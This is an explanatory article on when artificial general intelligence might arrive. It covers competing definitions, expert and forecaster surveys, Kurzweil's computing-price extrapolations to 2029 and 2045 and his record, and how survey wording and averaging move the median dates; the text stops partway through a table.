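# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? The forecasts, their record, and the case that today's computing methods cannot get there

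## What do AGI, the singularity and an arrival date mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. People have predicted when it will arrive since the 1950s, although they have never agreed on a test for it. These predictions now influence investment and government planning.

In 2026, answers to the question of when AGI will arrive ranged from "now" to the middle of the century and beyond. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters in September that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or perhaps 2029, according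 to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regularly surveyed group of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, gave a median year of 2050. A median year is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

These people disagree about the pace of AI. They are also, in part, dating different events.

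### The events behind the dates

Benaich doesn't define AGI in his prediction, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so it is unclear how anyone could judge it right or wrong in a year's time. Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify what counts as "most". When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

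Some of the confusion comes from conflating how general a system is with how intelligent it is, a distinction Musser draws in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers only generality, so he holds that AGI arrived several years ago. Others now use the term for something closer to superhuman intelligence. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that this looseness is convenient for companies raising money on the term. That may be a fair complaint about the term on its own, but it applies less to the surveys, whose organisers specify what they are asking.

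The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which drew 2,778 respondents, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks that require being human, such as sitting on a jury, and consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. Another group of respondents estimated the date of full automation of labor, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a weaker definition of HLMI, which required machines only to match a typical human in most professions, so its HLMI dates are not comparable with those from the 2023 survey.

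LEAP's definition is the most exact of those in wide use. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for a commercially available system:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
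- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

This is a demanding test. A system that beat nine in ten accountants, lawyers and programmers would still fail if it fell short in a single office occupation, or if it needed $600 of computing to replace $100 of human work. But the definition doesn't require physical work, so an AI could pass while plumbers and nurses kept their jobs.

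The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose dates are at the early end of the spread, defines its milestones by what AI could replace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

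| Event | What must be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 (AI Impacts) |
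| AGI as LEAP defines it | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Full automation of labor | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 (AI Impacts) |

The 69-year gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor is hard to explain by any difference between the two events, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every job. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question was only about whether such machines could be built. More likely, people picture something different when they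 read "occupations" than when they read "tasks", which is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects the economy. After American factories began using electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be far shorter for AGI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

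Definitions don't explain the whole spread, though. Lifland and colleagues set a higher skill bar than LEAP, top experts instead of the 90th percentile, yet expect a system to clear it about two decades sooner. Timing may explain part of that gap, because LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026 and the AI Futures forecast dates from November. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

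*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this dispute to philosophical views of technological change, particularly on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating, hold steady or stall. Someone who sees the past two centuries as one long exponential will read a new AI result as a continuation of that growth, while someone who thinks every growth process eventually levels off will read it as a sign that the slowdown is near. Fisher and Severini go a little far in holding that such questions are not open to scientific proof. Evidence does change people's views, since Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward sharply within three months because of a new measurement of how fast one company was progressing. But how much it changes them depends a good deal on what people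 already believed about technology.

### The singularity

The singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can follow or predict. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said in the 1950s that technology was approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier version of the idea, from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and concluded that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

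At least nine overlapping theories of the singularity have since appeared. In the most influential, machines that can improve their own design set off an "intelligence explosion". Other writers use the term for the merger of human biology with machine intelligence, or for a point beyond which we cannot predict the future.

AGI is a level of ability, while the singularity is a claim about what follows once machines reach it, so a date for AGI is not a date for the singularity. What follows depends largely on whether AI can speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, or is held back by things that stay slow, such as experiments, factories and the supply of electricity. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that technological improvement would then accelerate dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two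 years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

### How to read a date

A complete forecast spreads probability over many years. AI Impacts asked each respondent for three points on that spread. Some named the years by which they considered HLMI 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

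Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. Her median year is 2040. These figures imply a 40% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040, or about 4% a year, and another 40% chance that it arrives in the four decades after that, or about 1% a year. The last 10% covers everything later, including never. Her single most likely year is probably in the 2030s, before her median, because the later half of her probability is spread over many more years than the earlier half.

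A newspaper could report this one forecast as "AGI by 2030", "AGI by 2040" or "AGI by 2080", and each would be misleading unless it included the probability. "AGI by 2040" on its own might come from someone who thinks the chance is one in ten or from someone who is almost certain. Without the probability, it is also hard to judge the forecast afterwards. If AGI has not arrived by 2041, that would not refute our forecaster, who gave that outcome even odds, but it would count heavily against someone who had said 95%.

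The difference between the most likely year and the median has already confused readers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI emerges in 2027, and many readers took the title as the group's expected date. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

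LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance only some years later. This figure is approximate because the medians of two separate questions cannot strictly be multiplied. The experts were forecasting when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the arrival of the system itself.

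### How present systems are made

Nearly all current forecasts assume that AGI will come from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic on numbers that represent an input, such as a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Large networks have many billions of weights, which start out more or less random.

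Training sets the weights. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No programmer writes down what the network should know about grammar or chemistry.

A large language model (LLM) is a network trained in this way to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. Musser notes that this requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Having captured some physics, for example, helps a network continue a physics textbook well. Almost all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, calculates for each word how relevant the other words in the passage are to it. A transformer can process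 all the words of a training passage at once, which made it practical to train on far more text than before.

A model trained only to predict the next word can continue text but doesn't reliably help people. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scorer such as a human rater or a program that checks whether code runs grades them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also let the model use extra computation when answering, so that it writes out its reasoning at length, tries several approaches and checks its work. This often improves the answer considerably without changing the model's weights.

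By December 2026 the best models can also operate software and carry out long professional tasks with little supervision. Fried reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. It can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. It can also find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected computer systems. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI has not officially said that it does. Nobody has shown a system that passes LEAP's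 test in every office occupation.

### What "a fundamental change" could mean

Skeptics often say that AGI needs a fundamental change in computer science. Fisher and Severini distinguish the limits of one kind of model from limits that would apply to any non-biological intelligence. A third possibility lies between those two, and each of the three claims needs different evidence.

1. A change of training method or architecture within deep learning. The system would still be a neural network with trained weights, but it might learn continually from experience, or learn from video and robots instead of mainly from text. The field has been through changes of this size before. The transformer was one, and the heavy use of reinforcement learning on LLMs was another. Since they happened during the very period from which forecasters take their trends, needing one more would not by itself wreck a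 date.

2. A change away from deep learning. Something other than trained neural networks would do the essential work, perhaps programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules. It would still run on digital computers. Trends in how well neural networks respond to more data and computation might then say little about when AGI arrives. The boundary is not sharp, because LLMs already call on conventional programs to cover their weak spots.

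3. A change of machine. On this view no program on a digital computer would be enough, however cleverly written, and AGI would need different hardware, such as quantum devices, circuits that work more like brain cells, or living tissue. Fisher and Severini attribute the strongest version to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn: that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution. If that were so, every date read from the progress of digital computing would lose its basis.

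People often cite evidence for the mildest of these claims as if it supported the most radical. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire Internet, and that it should learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less. That is a serious criticism of LLMs. Addressing it might take a better training method or something other than neural networks, but the criticism gives no reason to think that the digital computer is the obstacle.

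LEAP's definition concerns performance and cost, not consciousness. Proof that a computer could never truly understand anything would therefore not change the 2050 median, unless the lack of understanding also made the computer fail at the work.

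## Why do futurists expect human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045?

Both years come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read text and recognise speech. In 1999 he first predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he added a prediction of a singularity by 2045. He reached both dates by extending a trend in the price of computing, building on an argument that others had begun four decades earlier.

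### From the intelligence explosion to a deadline

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the idea of runaway machine intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought anyone who could build that could build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for slightly more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He put the cost at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical account of Kurzweil and his forerunners.

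Good developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one such activity, then it can design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument covers what would follow from the first such machine but not when that machine will arrive, so a date has to come from somewhere else.

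Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for it in hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job:

- The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion at a time, ten times a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10⁹) instructions a second.
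- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) a second.

At the rate of progress of the late 1990s, a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in the 2020s. The weak step is the last one, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec attributed to a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov used, so the check adds little support to the estimate.

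His own forecast had moved decades later by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years. By 2004 he put the brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second and expected a personal computer to match it in about 2030. If component costs fall a hundredfold each decade, as his 1974 chart showed, the higher brain estimate adds ten years to the forecast, and cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds about thirty.

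Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence with Moravec's timetable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a forecast "based largely" on the steady improvement of hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

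Vinge was less confident in the rest of the essay. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If so, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so human-level machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

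### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead of scaling up the retina. He took 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each and 200 calculations a second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but a 200-fold increase takes fewer than eight doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the two estimates therefore lead to dates only a little under eight years apart.

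The doubling time is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019, but he expected the broader trend to continue. Chips were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. As each earlier technology levelled off, another had taken over, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

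His explanation for the pattern, the law of accelerating returns, is that each generation of a technology helps people to build the next. In its simplest form the model has two quantities: V, the computing power a dollar buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

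V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Something that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. He then added spending on computers, which also grows exponentially, so the doubling time itself shrinks. The curve he fitted to his data implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 11 in the early 2020s and 8 by 2049.

This result depends heavily on the first equation. If further discoveries get harder to turn into faster machines, so that V grows only with the square root of W, the same model makes V rise in a straight line, with no explosion. Kurzweil considered his assumption conservative because innovations in chips and in computer design multiply each other's effects, and the record of twentieth-century computing supports him. There is much less evidence for his extension of the law to all of evolution and technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* points out that his chart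 of milestones, from early life to modern inventions, really shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. Any list that includes more events from recent times because people remember them better would look much the same.

Kurzweil concluded from the fitted curve that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and dated the singularity to 2045, as follows.

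Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. The world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all living human brains. He did not call this the singularity, because it did "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He decided that the expansion would be profound enough by the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

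Nothing in the calculation explains why Kurzweil chose a billion. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. Kurzweil's more generous figures make this harder to explain. He thought that, with special-purpose chips and borrowed time on other people's machines, $1,000 might buy 10²⁰ calculations a second in the early 2030s. One year's new computers would then have a thousand times the capacity of humanity, more than a decade before his singularity.

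The calculation also does not use Good's explosion. Kurzweil believed that a machine at the human level would "necessarily soar past it", but 2045 is the year he expected computing to reach a certain price.

### Changing the doubling time

Anyone can redo the sum with one formula:

arrival year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting level)

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000. A human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 8 million times as fast, a gap of about 23 doublings (log₂ 8,000,000 ≈ 23). At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one brain in 2023.

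The target for the singularity is 10²⁶. Reaching it takes 30 doublings from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s (say, 2032), or 20 from the more generous 10²⁰.

| Doubling time | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys 10²⁶, starting from 10²⁰ in 2032 | $1,000 buys 10²⁶, starting from 10¹⁷ in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2010 | 2040 | 2044 |
| 8 months | 2015 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 10 months | 2019 | 2049 | 2057 |
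| 12 months | 2023 | 2052 | 2062 |
| 18 months | 2034 | 2062 | 2077 |
| 24 months | 2046 | 2072 | 2092 |

For Kurzweil's main figure for the early 2030s to lead to a singularity in 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months, far faster than anything in his data. With the generous figure, it would have to double every eight months, which is roughly what his accelerating curve implies for the 2040s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the acceleration continuing. Steady doubling at the 2001 pace would delay the singularity by at least seven years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil himself used a slower rate, expecting a billionfold gain per dollar over the next 25 years. That is a doubling every ten months, which would put the singularity in 2049 with the generous figure or 2057 with the main one.

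The last two columns take Kurzweil's figures for the early 2030s as given, so a slowdown before then would push those dates back further. A hidden assumption also makes the dates in the column for one brain about six years earlier, by his own reckoning. He assumed that from 2000 onwards the work would be done by circuits specialised for neural-network arithmetic, at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary processors for the same work.

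### Does faster hardware bring the software?

Kurzweil agreed that hardware as fast as a brain is "necessary but not sufficient" for a mind. The dispute is over whether the software would be ready at the same time.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that nobody could write the software needed for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Such understanding, they said, doesn't grow exponentially but comes in irregular flashes of insight between long stretches of laboratory work. They also described a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more elaborate their theories become. They thought better brain scans would not be enough either. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching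 the Singularity*, they observed that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not allow anyone to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

Moravec's history offers them weak support. By 2004 several supercomputers could exceed 10 trillion operations a second, the figure he had given in the 1980s for a whole brain, and none was remotely intelligent. But he had raised his estimate tenfold by then, and AI researchers did not have access to those machines.

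Kurzweil had already answered in the 2005 book that scanning tools were doubling in resolution every year and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He also argued that the brain's design was simpler than its wiring suggested. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but it repeats one basic pattern billions of times. The genome specifies only the rules for repeating it. Researchers in Texas had simulated a piece of cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons. The simulation learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye much as people and animals do, and removing parts of it had effects like those of real cerebellar damage in rabbits.

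That was good neuroscience, but it was far from reasoning or language. On vision, Kurzweil could report only preliminary models of two brain areas, and thirty-six other visual areas remained. Allen and Greaves's forecast of brain science looks sounder than Kurzweil's.

Developers have since built large language models that can carry out long professional tasks, and they did it by training neural networks, without a theory of cognition. For much of what people use intelligence for, Allen and Greaves were wrong about what the software required. Kurzweil was wrong about the most likely route, since these systems did not come from scanning brains and copying their design. But in his 2001 essay he also suggested another route, which was to train massive neural networks to understand language and then have them read "all of the world's literature", and he expected computers to be reading on their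 own by the 2010s. In the 1960s, Good similarly expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Hardware also contributes more directly to progress than Allen and Greaves allowed, because developers can often get a more capable model by using more computation to train it. But the date when $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing is still a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Moravec thought that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, since nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Yet in the same article he noted that developers could train a program on a big computer and copy the result into any number of small ones. Such copying is why training runs as large as GPT-6 Astra's now make sense. When companies will spend billions on a single system,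 human-level AI could arrive well before $1,000 buys that much computing.

The objection still holds for any ability that training fails to produce. If AGI needs something that more data and computation can't supply, researchers may have to understand what is missing before they can build it, and the complexity brake would apply to that work.

### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate, according to Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates are much lower, but doesn't give the figures. The 86% figure is not much use as a measure of accuracy because Kurzweil graded his own predictions and could interpret vague words such as "commonplace" generously.

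Individual predictions are more informative. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat a human at chess by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 1999 he correctly predicted that drones would be common in warfare by 2009. He also expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, which was right about the direction but perhaps a few years early. He has done worse on the human body. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, but it could not. These are too few predictions to give him a score, but the successes are in computing and the clear failure is in medicine, where progress has to wait for experiments on living people. That is a bad sign for his 2045 forecast, because his singularity involves joining human brains to machines.

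The outlook for 2029 is much better. The date sounded eccentric in 1999 but now falls well inside the range of serious opinion. Kurzweil recalls in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* that when he first gave the date, a conference at Stanford discussed it and estimated that it would take a hundred years. In the same interview, given around the publication of his 2024 book, he called 2029 "a conservative view". At the end of 2026, his date is close to the one Demis Hassabis expects, later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, and 21 years before the LEAP panel's median.

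Whether he is right will depend on which version of the prediction people judge him by. In 2005 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. This is the easiest version to meet, because language models are best at conversation. He has also said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Read literally, that includes physical work, which makes it a harder test than LEAP's.

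The event predicted for 2045 has also changed. In 2005, the prediction was that new machines built in 2045 would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. According to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". In the book, he places the singularity some time in the 2040s, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*. A millionfold is about ten doublings short of a billionfold, and the new event depends on brain surgery or something like it, which charts of computer prices can't date.

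## When do AI researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect AGI?

Kurzweil worked out his dates himself, from one trend in the price of computing. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median year of 2047 for machines that can do every task. In 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave 2050 for AGI, while its superforecasters, who have a tested record of accurate forecasts, gave 2047. The heads of the big AI companies mostly name years before 2030.

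The three medians are much closer together than the individual answers behind them, which differ by decades. Changing a few words of the question can also shift the medians by decades.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using almost the same questions each time. The dates below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and the 2016 sample size comes from AI Impacts' list of older surveys.

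| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labor by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The organisers of the 2023 survey wrote to around 20,000 people, every author they could reach who had published at six venues the previous year. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that about 15% took part, which is respectable for such a large mailing. The organisers paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about the dangers of AI had little more reason than others to take part.

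Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in a preprint of the same paper that people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a date slightly before 2047.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next fifteen months or so, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The larger sample doesn't explain the second shift, because researchers from the four newly added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Individual forecasts remained as scattered as before, although only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

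AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and replicating a machine-learning paper. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for AI doing everything moved thirteen years earlier. Most of the individual tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the researchers may have changed their general impression of AI more than their expectations of what it would do next.

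AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then, at least one of the forecasts looked too late. The median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the month the survey came out, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by its AI agents.

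### Why "tasks" and "occupations" give such different dates

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from more optimistic people answering one of them. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the two sets of questions differ in several ways besides the words "tasks" and "occupations".

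Only respondents asked when HLMI would arrive were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those asked about full automation could allow for wars and other disasters. This may explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if researchers thought a lasting interruption of science was very likely.

The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for that too. They therefore reached the main question with the hardest case they could think of fresh in mind. Respondents asked about HLMI had no such prompt, and "every task" is abstract enough that they could answer without thinking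 of any particular task.

Respondents may also have read the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them. Based on AI Impacts' tests of the wording, Grace and colleagues think respondents may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.

The 2116 forecast would deserve more weight than the 2047 one if thinking about hard cases made forecasts more accurate, but the cases researchers chose give reason to doubt that it does. For the last occupation to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). These jobs were close to their own, and mathematics has since become the field in which AI has most exceeded predictions.

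The survey also produced a third estimate, which is much closer to the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, a researcher who had seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years would expect the rest to take another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. This assumes no acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress in their own area had sped up. But each projection covers only one area, and a machine that can do everything would not be possible until the slowest area reached human level.

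### How wording and averaging move the median

The date also depends on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave years put the 50% point for HLMI in 2040, while the half who gave probabilities put it in 2057. Asking for years also produced earlier dates in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that unsure people cautiously give low probabilities for fairly near years, but when asked to name a year, they choose one they can easily imagine. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047.

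Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one date. This requires judgement in fitting curves to the answers and in combining those curves, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

The choice of how to combine them can matter a great deal. Take three researchers who each think that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, if it hasn't already, and whose medians are 10, 20 and 100 years away. There are at least three ways to summarise them:

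- The middle of the three medians is 20 years.
- The average of the three medians is 43 years.
- Averaging the probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, gives a 50% chance after 23 years.

If the most sceptical researcher's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the results would be 20, 343 and 28 years. AI Impacts' method is therefore fairly robust to a few extreme answers, but they still affect its result. That result isn't the date that the "typical" researcher expects, although newspapers usually describe it that way.

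Curve fitting affects the distant dates more. People who supplied probabilities usually did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which in 2023 meant 2073 at the latest. Someone who gave full automation a 20% chance by 2073 did not say when the chance would reach 50%, so that date came from the fitted curve. A good part of the 2116 date therefore reflects the curve's shape, and the difference between 2116 and, say, 2090 is too uncertain to rely on.

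### LEAP and the forecasting platforms

AI researchers know AI but are not trained forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute built LEAP to survey a wider range of people every month. According to the launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel began with 339 experts. It also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

The AGI dates come from the eighth wave of questions, which panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, Forecasting Research Institute reports. Experts put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at 80%, so the rough unconditional figures are lower:

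| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
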